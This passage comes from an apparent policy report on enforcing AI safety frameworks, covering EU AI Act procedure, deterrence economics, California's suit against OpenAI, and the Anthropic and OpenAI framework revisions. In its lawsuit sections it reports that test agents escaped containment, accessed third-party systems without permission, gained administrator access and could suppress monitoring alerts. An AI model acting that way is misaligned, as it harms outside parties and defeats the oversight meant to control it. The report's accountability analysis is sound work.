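8. The Commission can reopen a closed case. The regulation lists several reasons, including broken commitments, ineffective measures, a closing decision based on false or incomplete information, and a significant change in the model's systemic risks.

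The regulation sets deadlines for the provider but none for reaching a decision, though the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the end of the conduct. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court. This gives officials time to understand a technically difficult case, but it also means that several generations of models can be replaced before the case ends.

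Interim measures are the quickest way to stop a dangerous release, and probably the easiest part of the procedure to challenge in court. Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings. A company could argue that this doesn't cover a power to keep its product off the market, which only the Act itself could create. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it request the restriction or withdrawal of a model, so the regulation only lets it use an existing power sooner. The penalty for disobeying an interim order is also unclear, because Article 101 lists refusal of an Article 93 measure as a ground for a fine but does not mention interim orders.

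The step that allows interim measures refers only to the time before proceedings open. On a literal reading, the Commission loses this option once it opens a case and would have to use Article 93 instead.

### The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic

The first case may concern the summer's break-ins. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission has not confirmed this. It had sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. If so, the questions reported in October and November were probably separate rounds.

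Opening proceedings against the companies would mainly be a step towards a possible fine and a public sign that the Commission considers the matter serious. It would not mean that either company had broken the law. It would add little to the Commission's powers to investigate, since officials can already demand documents and test models.

Politics may also affect whether the Commission opens a case. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg suggests that the cases could raise tensions with Washington. The Commission has full discretion over opening a case, so it could delay or drop one for diplomatic reasons without breaking the regulation.

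### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The companies' most obvious defence is the Act's research exemption. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions but also covers testing and development before a model reaches the market. It reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents.

A Commission official takes the opposite view in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), saying that an escape can bring a model within the Act. This is intuitive, since the exemption was presumably written for tests that stay in the laboratory. But the exemption depends on what the developer was doing and whether the model was on the market, and an unplanned escape changes neither. The exception for real-world tests may not help the Commission much either, because it most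 naturally covers trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face.

The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use. KultureGeek contrasts this duty with the research exemption. The breach would then be a poor risk assessment before the test, regardless of what the models did afterwards. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The companies can reply that they are not the "provider" of a model they have never offered to anyone.

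That reply would not work for every model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it was plainly that model's provider, and an exemption for work before a model reaches the market is hard to apply to Sol. The Commission would probably do best to base its case on Sol and the duty to assess risk, so it doesn't have to defend the broader claim that any test falls under the Act once a model escapes.

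Timing could be a further obstacle, because the break-in came before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Act's duties already applied to newer models, so a company may have broken the law in July without being liable to a fine for it. EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the conduct took place. The Commission could avoid this problem by showing that a failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued after 2 August.

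### When a fine is large enough to deter

Economists since Gary Becker, who set out the theory in 1968, have modelled deterrence as a comparison of two sums. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is larger than what it gains from the breach:

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the probability that the authority detects the breach and makes the company pay the fine, *F* is the amount of the fine, and *G* is the gain from the breach.

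Suppose a developer skips the safeguards in its framework, releases a model before its competitors and earns an extra €300 million. Its worldwide turnover in the previous year was €20 billion, so the highest possible fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of that, or €600 million. The fine deters the developer only if *p*, the probability of receiving it, is greater than 300/600, or 50 percent.

That condition is hard to meet because *p* is the chance that several steps all succeed. If the Commission has a 70 percent chance of discovering the breach and then a 70 percent chance of proving it, *p* is 49 percent. The expected fine is €294 million, and the breach is still profitable. This assumes the maximum fine; if the Commission imposed half of that, even a company certain to be fined would break even.

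Delay also weakens the threat of a fine. A company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year would treat a €600 million fine due in four years as a cost of about €410 million today, so the probability of being fined would have to rise to 73 percent to deter it.

If a court counts this breach as one violation, California's $1 million cap cannot deter it, because even a developer certain to be fined would keep almost all of its €300 million gain. If a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, California would have to prove more than 300 violations for the fines to outweigh the gain. New York, which caps fines at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, would have to prove 101.

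The turnover rule also favours companies that grow quickly. If the developer's sales rise from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, a maximum fine based on the earlier figure is still €600 million, or 1 percent of current sales. The gain from an early release would probably grow with the business. If it tripled to €900 million, the maximum fine would be less than the gain, even if the developer were certain to be fined. A long investigation might partly correct this, because EU competition law normally treats the "preceding" year as the one before the decision. If the same reading applies here, the maximum would rise with the developer's sales while the Commission investigated.

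From 2028, an Illinois auditor must have access to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor must report every material deviation from the law, and the Attorney General receives a redacted copy of the report. This should make detection much more likely, but the fines are too small for that to change the result of a calculation like the one above. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but the EU has no routine outside audit, so the Commission may struggle to detect violations often enough for the fine to deter them. Combining the Illinois audit with the EU fine would deter violations far better than either does alone.

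The formula leaves out consequences that may matter more to a developer than the fine, such as researchers leaving or a private lawsuit. Losing access to a market is probably the largest of these. If the developer in the example had sales of €4 billion a year in Europe, a three-month restriction would cost it about €1 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine, though the lost profit would be smaller. Developers know that the Commission may hesitate to use this power because a restriction would also hurt their customers.

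### Evidence from paper mills and day-care centres

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied fines on American pulp and paper mills that broke water pollution limits. In the year after a fine, the violation rate among mills in the same state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of the drop came from the regulator's reputation. Mills across the state saw that it was willing to impose fines and expected to be fined for their own violations. Sanctions without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect.

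One fine raised the other mills' estimate of *p* in the formula. This is encouraging for a regulator with few staff, since it can influence every company without punishing each one. The first fine under the AI Act could likewise affect developers well beyond the one fined. Until then, developers have little evidence of how willing the Commission is to use its powers.

The comparison is imperfect. The mills had numerical discharge limits and regularly reported their own discharges, so a regulator could often prove a violation by comparing two numbers. Proving that a developer failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much harder. The study also measured reported pollution, so part of the improvement could in principle reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual discharges. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so their regulator would also have far fewer chances to build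 a reputation than one that supervises a whole industry of mills.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. They studied ten day-care centres in Israel. After a few weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose to about twice the earlier level and stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

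Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt obliged not to keep the staff waiting, until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. The second explanation fits SB 53 fairly well. A developer that does not know how the state will respond to a broken framework has reason to be careful, and the statute reduces that uncertainty by capping the penalty at $1 million per violation.

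Critics have questioned how far the study's lesson extends. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner argued in *Freakonomics* (2005) that the fine was too small and that a fine of $100 would probably have ended the late pickups. The sample of ten centres was also small, and because the experiment did not measure the parents' motives, it cannot establish which explanation is right. It shows only that a small fine can backfire.

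Companies may also respond differently from parents. A safety team that wants to delay a release has a stronger argument if it can tell managers that going ahead would break the law, even if the fine is trivial. But a finance department may just count a $1 million fine as a cost of the release. New York and Illinois make this somewhat harder by raising the maximum to $3 million for later violations, though that is still a small sum for a large developer. An order to withdraw a model is much harder to treat as a cost, because a company that obeys it cannot pay to keep selling the model.

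## Lawsuits over broken safety promises

SB 53 and the AI Act impose duties written specifically for AI developers. Much older laws forbid any business from misleading the public, and courts can use them to enforce a safety promise even if no statute required it. California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in.

### What makes a statement deceptive

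In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces it, set out its test for deception in 1983. It has to show that:

- a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead;
- consumers who were acting reasonably would have taken it in the misleading way;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

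The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. California's Unfair Competition Law is similarly broad. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practices, and a practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public.

A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have been sincere when it made the promise and changed its mind later. Safety frameworks are easier to challenge as deceptive than most promises because they stay on the company's website. If a framework describes what the company does before each release and the company has stopped doing it, the description is now false.

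Courts also ignore general boasts and aspirations. OpenAI's leaders once wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", a line quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No evidence could prove that false. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the court considered such codes aspirational. Courts take specific claims more seriously. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a federal court let shareholders sue over the company's statements about its safety record, including its accident rate. Both cases arose under securities law, which protects investors and requires more proof of intent, but consumer law makes a similar distinction between facts and aspirations.

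Applied to the frameworks and disputes of the past two years, the test gives roughly these results:

| Promise | Could a court find it false? | Would it matter to customers? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI will not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a named test | Yes, by looking at the score | Probably, since they rely on the model's answers |
| OpenAI applies misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Perhaps, but the two sides dispute when the rule applies | Mostly to businesses that an escaped model could attack |
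| OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk | Only with evidence that its own staff thought otherwise | To some |
| Google runs new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | With difficulty, since "material" has no number | To few |
| A company "may consider" a pause | No, because it has promised nothing | Irrelevant |

Materiality may be the hardest element to prove, since customers have little personal stake in most of the harms that a safety framework addresses. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, but a company can try to rebut the presumption. In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could also point out that it explained its reading of the disputed rule in the system card. That defense is only partly convincing, because few customers read system cards and fine print does not normally cure a misleading claim.

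A rule in European consumer law fits the problem more closely. Under a 2005 directive, a business misleads consumers if it claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. The directive defines a code as rules for traders who agree to be bound by them, so the rule suits the EU's Code of Practice better than a framework that one company wrote for itself.

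### The privacy-policy precedent

Privacy policies began much as safety frameworks did. In the 1990s few American laws required websites to have one, so companies wrote their own. In 1998 the FTC brought its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. GeoCities had told members that it would not share details such as their income and occupation without permission, but the FTC alleged that it had disclosed them to marketers. GeoCities settled without admitting a violation or paying a fine. The settlement became a binding FTC order, known as a consent order, that required GeoCities to describe its practices truthfully.

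The FTC soon applied the same reasoning to accidents. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email that accidentally showed its recipients the addresses of all 669 subscribers to a reminder service connected with the antidepressant Prozac. The FTC argued that Lilly's promise of confidentiality implied that the company took reasonable precautions, such as training staff and testing the program that sent the email. This is the closest privacy case to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not intend that either.

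Lilly paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It can seek civil penalties once the company breaks an order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's usual way of making first offenders repay money through the courts.

Facebook went through both stages, first a consent order and then a penalty for breaking it. In 2011 the FTC alleged that the company had repeatedly shared or made public information that it had told users they could keep private. Facebook paid nothing, but the order, which became final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy settings and required it to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users. The FTC concluded that Facebook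 had broken the order, in part by misleading users about how much they could control what apps learned about them through their friends' accounts. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. Google had paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking its own FTC order, which was less than a year old.

A first false promise cost these companies very little in itself, but it put them under an order that was expensive to break. This suggests that the first successful case against an AI developer may matter more for the terms a court can enforce afterwards than for its penalty.

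The precedent has weaknesses. Facebook's outside assessor, PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working during part of the period in which the FTC later found violations. Seven years passed between the order and the penalty. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement, partly because they thought it left the company's business model intact. Nearly all the privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have ruled on few of the FTC's arguments. And a privacy policy concerns the customer's own data, so its materiality is much easier to show than that of a promise about bioweapons.

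### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies the state may add later.

The claim under the Unfair Competition Law covers both what OpenAI said and what it did. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If OpenAI's words were close to that, they suit a deception claim because they describe present conduct and can be checked against the company's logs. On the conduct itself, the state alleges that agents accessed third-party systems without permission,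 including non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The second claim, public nuisance, does not require a false statement. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a neighbourhood's air. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. If a court accepts this argument, it could judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate even if the developer had fully followed its framework, something SB 53 barely allows.

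California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named companies, the maximum would be $400,000. But courts can also count misleading communications as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing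 of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A court might count a deceptive safety statement in the same way if thousands of customers received it.

Bonta opened a formal investigation around the end of the summer and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state now accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI did tell the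 state that there were more than 80 incidents, so the dispute seems to be about how much information it handed over. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools to settle this, because it can question employees under oath and ask the judge to punish a refusal.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so. The point about other labs has some support, since Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that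 many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. That would help OpenAI argue that its precautions were not unreasonable for the industry, but it would not excuse a false statement about them.

No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### Why the state used older law

The first page of the complaint bases its two claims on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's power to end a public nuisance, not on SB 53. The $2,500 penalty that the state requests also comes from the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still support the first claim indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice. The state could therefore cite a failure to follow OpenAI's framework as a breach of SB 53.

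The state probably had several reasons not to base the case on SB 53. State officials had already said that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would have led to a dispute over which of two documents counted. SB 53 also has a good-faith defence for false statements, while the Unfair Competition Law can apply to an honest mistake if it was likely to deceive. Finally, SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but the state mainly wants OpenAI to test its models differently.

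Politics may have mattered too. The Trump administration's task force exists to challenge state AI laws, and xAI's appeal could weaken disclosure laws of this kind. A general law against misleading the public, which applies equally to car dealers and drug companies, is much harder to challenge.

### The 2025 agreement

California already had a safety agreement with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and Attorney General Rob Bonta oversees charitable assets in the state, so OpenAI needed him not to oppose its conversion into a business with a conventional share structure. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Delaware's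 attorney general, who examined the same restructuring, described a committee of the nonprofit's board that could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the directors of the business must also put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

These terms are firmer than anything in a framework because OpenAI cannot rewrite them alone. But the committee's power to stop a release does not help much in a case like this one, where the damage comes from a model under test, unless the committee also closely examines how the company runs its tests.

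The agreement also lacks the legal force that made Facebook's second violation so costly, because no court issued it. The state would have to sue and prove a breach before a judge could order anything, and neither of the two claims in the present case is for breach of the agreement. Critics doubted its strength before the break-in. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission. They were mainly concerned about charity and money, but safety was part of the mission they wanted protected.

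If California wins or settles on terms that a judge approves, OpenAI will be under a court order for the first time in this dispute. Violating that order would be less risky for the company than violating an FTC order. California's Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, or for each day of a continuing one, so the penalty for a single continuing violation could reach about $2.2 million a year. Many separate violations would raise the total, and a judge can also punish a company for contempt.

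### Other states and the FTC

Other officials have used milder tools over the same incident. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also called on the company to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. A letter has no legal force, but a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. Alabama has gone further by issuing a subpoena.

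Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the break-in. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims, four of them for deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida argues that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida should find materiality easier to prove than California will, because the users who heard the assurance are also the people it says were harmed.

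An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Outsiders can ask the FTC to act but cannot force it to. The privacy group EPIC (2024) had already filed a complaint about OpenAI under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Private groups have brought a case similar to California's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought jointly with Public Citizen and two others, seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Because it names several developers, the suit answers the charge that critics are singling out OpenAI. Unlike the Attorney General, however, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court ruled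 in 2023 that staff time an organisation spent responding to the practice can sometimes meet this test.

### Whether lawsuits are a good way to enforce safety promises

The main advantage of this route is that the law already exists. Every American state has a consumer protection statute, and so do countries without any frontier AI law. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. General law also covers blog posts, interviews and sales material, so a company cannot escape it by moving a promise out of its framework. A judge can also order a company to change how it works, which matters more than a fine if the danger is continuing.

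However, the court would have to define secure testing in its order and update the definition as models change. Judges have no particular expertise in this, and PwC's experience at Facebook suggests that appointing an outside assessor does not solve the problem by itself.

Lawsuits can also take many years. California's best-known nuisance case, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Outcomes also vary. The appeals court in that case accepted that paint makers had created a public nuisance by promoting a product they knew to be dangerous, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing in 2021. A developer deciding today how to isolate its test environment can learn little from these cases about what a court will expect. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state would first have to show that it was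 likely to win.

The objection about candour is more serious for AI than for most industries, because so much of what outsiders know comes from the developers. California is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including the company's count of more than 80 incidents. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he noted the company's nearly a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. A lawyer at another lab could therefore reasonably advise against publishing similar reports.

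An activist had earlier used the same law to sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and California's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2002. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report, citing the ruling, and settled the case in 2003.

A company can avoid liability for deception by describing its weaknesses accurately. OpenAI's October report on suppressed alerts, for example, makes it harder to argue that the company misled anyone about its monitoring after that date. Accurate disclosure does not protect a developer against the nuisance claim, because an honest report that it keeps losing control of its models is strong evidence that its testing endangers the public, and publishing the report earlier only gives the state that evidence sooner.

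## Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

A company that expects to see its own words quoted in a complaint may write fewer of them. Applied to safety frameworks, this worry becomes a short argument:

1. The company writes the duty that the law then enforces.
2. A strict duty is easier to breach than a loose one.
3. The authority fines breaches.
4. The company can therefore lower the fines it expects to pay by writing a looser duty.

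### What a strict promise costs

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of its framework. It thinks it has a 20 percent chance of breaching the strict version and a 2 percent chance of breaching the loose one. The authority would detect and prove half of all breaches. The expected penalty is the chance of a breach, times the chance that the authority detects and proves it, times the fine. If the fine is €600 million, the expected penalty for the strict version is 0.20 × 0.50 × €600 million, or €60 million.

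| Fine | Strict promise | Loose promise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 million | €60 million | €6 million | €54 million |
| €1 million | €100,000 | €10,000 | €90,000 |

With the larger fine, the strict promise is worth making only if the credibility it adds is worth more than €54 million to the company. With the smaller fine, which is close to California's cap for a single violation, that threshold falls to €90,000.

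Better detection widens the gap in cost between a strict promise and a loose one. If an audit caught every breach, the strict promise would cost €108 million more. A large fine combined with a routine audit deters breaches best, but it also gives a company the most reason to promise little.

A company can also word a strict promise vaguely instead of loosening it. If vague wording cuts the chance of proving a breach from 50 to 5 percent, the expected penalty for the strict promise falls to €6 million, the same as for the loose one.

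The calculation so far treats the chance of a breach as fixed, although the company can reduce it. Suppose it could spend €30 million on safeguards and cut its risk of breaching the strict promise from 20 to 5 percent. Its expected penalty would fall from €60 million to €15 million, a saving of €45 million that would more than cover the spending. With a €1 million fine, the same safeguards would save only €75,000 in expected penalties. Large fines therefore discourage strict promises but push companies to work harder to keep the promises they still make.

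The argument also holds only if the same law lets a company write its own duties and fines it heavily for breaking them, and frontier AI laws mostly don't do both. California lets companies write their own duties, but its fines are small. The EU can impose much larger fines, but a company can't loosen its duties under the AI Act by rewriting its framework. Both conditions are met more easily under general consumer law, where a company chooses its own public statements and small penalties can add up.

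### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. The company still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk. In the second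 case, it would delay until it matched them. A close race with at least one careless competitor would meet neither condition.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that from the policy's second version on, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They add that version 3.0 lowers none of the safeguards already in place. Their first reaction to the new version was negative, but they came to think that admitting a limit was better than keeping a pledge the company would not honour. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

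Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

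Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason that resembles the argument about penalties. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Anthropic had imposed this penalty on itself, and the pressure threatened the accuracy of its capability assessments more than the wording of its commitments. A fine could create the same pressure, because a developer's own tests usually decide whether a strict duty applies.

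Competition explains the dropped pledge much better than legal exposure does. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Gallagher recalls that policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. He also thought meeting the higher security requirements could mean pausing for years, which would cost Anthropic far more than a $1 million fine.

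By February 2026, SB 53's duty to follow a framework probably did not cover the pledge anyway. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge, would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". Two months later it openly dropped the pledge, its best-known commitment, and gave its reasons.

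Legal exposure more plausibly explains that separation. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says the compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. But Anthropic had other reasons to keep two documents. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that differs from California's definition, and the company changes the policy often, listing four further versions between April and 8 July 2026. Keeping the documents separate avoids reopening a legal document each time.

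Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, including its financial penalties for companies that break their framework commitments. This is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic only wanted to avoid liability, because the penalties are small and also apply to its competitors. Nothing public shows what its lawyers advised, or whether it would have written a firmer compliance framework if breaking one carried no penalty.

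### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's case fits the argument about penalties better. OpenAI kept the rule on halting development in its voluntary Preparedness Framework but left it out of the softer Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It says it designed the new document to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, while the older one covers practices that may go further. If competition were the main cause, OpenAI would have had more reason to weaken the Preparedness Framework, which contains the more demanding promises.

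The timing is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The new document leaves out the safeguard at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex three months earlier. But the EU's power to fine was due to begin in August, and OpenAI needed a public summary of its framework for the Code of Practice, so it would have had to write something that spring even without the accusation.

OpenAI also gives a reason for having two documents that is unrelated to penalties. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes and does not depend on their computing thresholds. That explains the legal document's different definitions but not its weaker promises. OpenAI could have copied the halting rule into the legal document as easily as it copied the definitions of the cyber tiers. Only drafts or internal correspondence could show why it did not, and a regulator could demand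 those.

The legal document is broader in places. According to Samadi, the Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The newer legal document adds loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, probably because the EU's Code names both. The law seems to have made OpenAI address more risks, though not very firmly. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and says only that it "may" consult outside experts. The public text is only a summary for EU purposes, so the AI Office may hold a fuller version with firmer terms.

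A weak promise that a state can enforce may still be worth more than a strong one that nobody can enforce. The public loses only if the company then weakens its voluntary document. Future revisions of the Preparedness Framework will be the best evidence of whether that is happening.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for a law or code to set minimum content for frameworks, so that companies can't reduce their duties to almost nothing. In the worked example, if the loosest framework the law allowed still carried a 15 percent chance of breach, the strict version would cost only €15 million more in expected fines, instead of €54 million more. The EU's Code moves in this direction by requiring measurable risk tiers. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with ready wording for some parts and placeholders for others.

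The objection is that nobody knows enough to write good minimums. Anthropic's policy says the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. Karnofsky fears that rigid rules would lead staff to satisfy the letter of a safeguard while ignoring its purpose. A minimum can also become the standard that everyone aims for, and OpenAI's phrase about baseline requirements suggests that this has begun. Politics will probably keep the minimum low too. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, which agrees with what CSIS found in the states. A company that cuts back its voluntary practice may therefore also be lowering the future legal minimum.

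Another option is to require companies to publish their reasons for every change. SB 53 already requires this for material changes to the framework it mandates, but not for changes to a separate voluntary document. Anthropic publishes its reasons voluntarily. Those for version 3.0 gave outsiders a lot to examine, but publishing them did not prevent the change.

Karnofsky objects that people already treat any loosening as dishonourable, which makes bad rules hard to fix. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected this. Making policies harder to loosen could therefore weaken first drafts, as fines do. His critics can answer that a promise has little value if it is easy to loosen. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.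 Another said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge, though Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. If such people are common, strict promises earn a company credibility with the staff it needs, and the company loses that credibility if it drops the promises.

Legislators could also penalise false statements but not missed targets. A developer that missed an ambitious target and admitted it would pay no fine, so fines would not discourage ambitious promises. The developer would also have less reason to hide a failure. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap works on a similar principle, but without a legal penalty for lying. The company publishes goals that are not "hard commitments" and grades its own progress towards them. Karnofsky expects more honest risk reports now that a bad result no longer triggers a pause.

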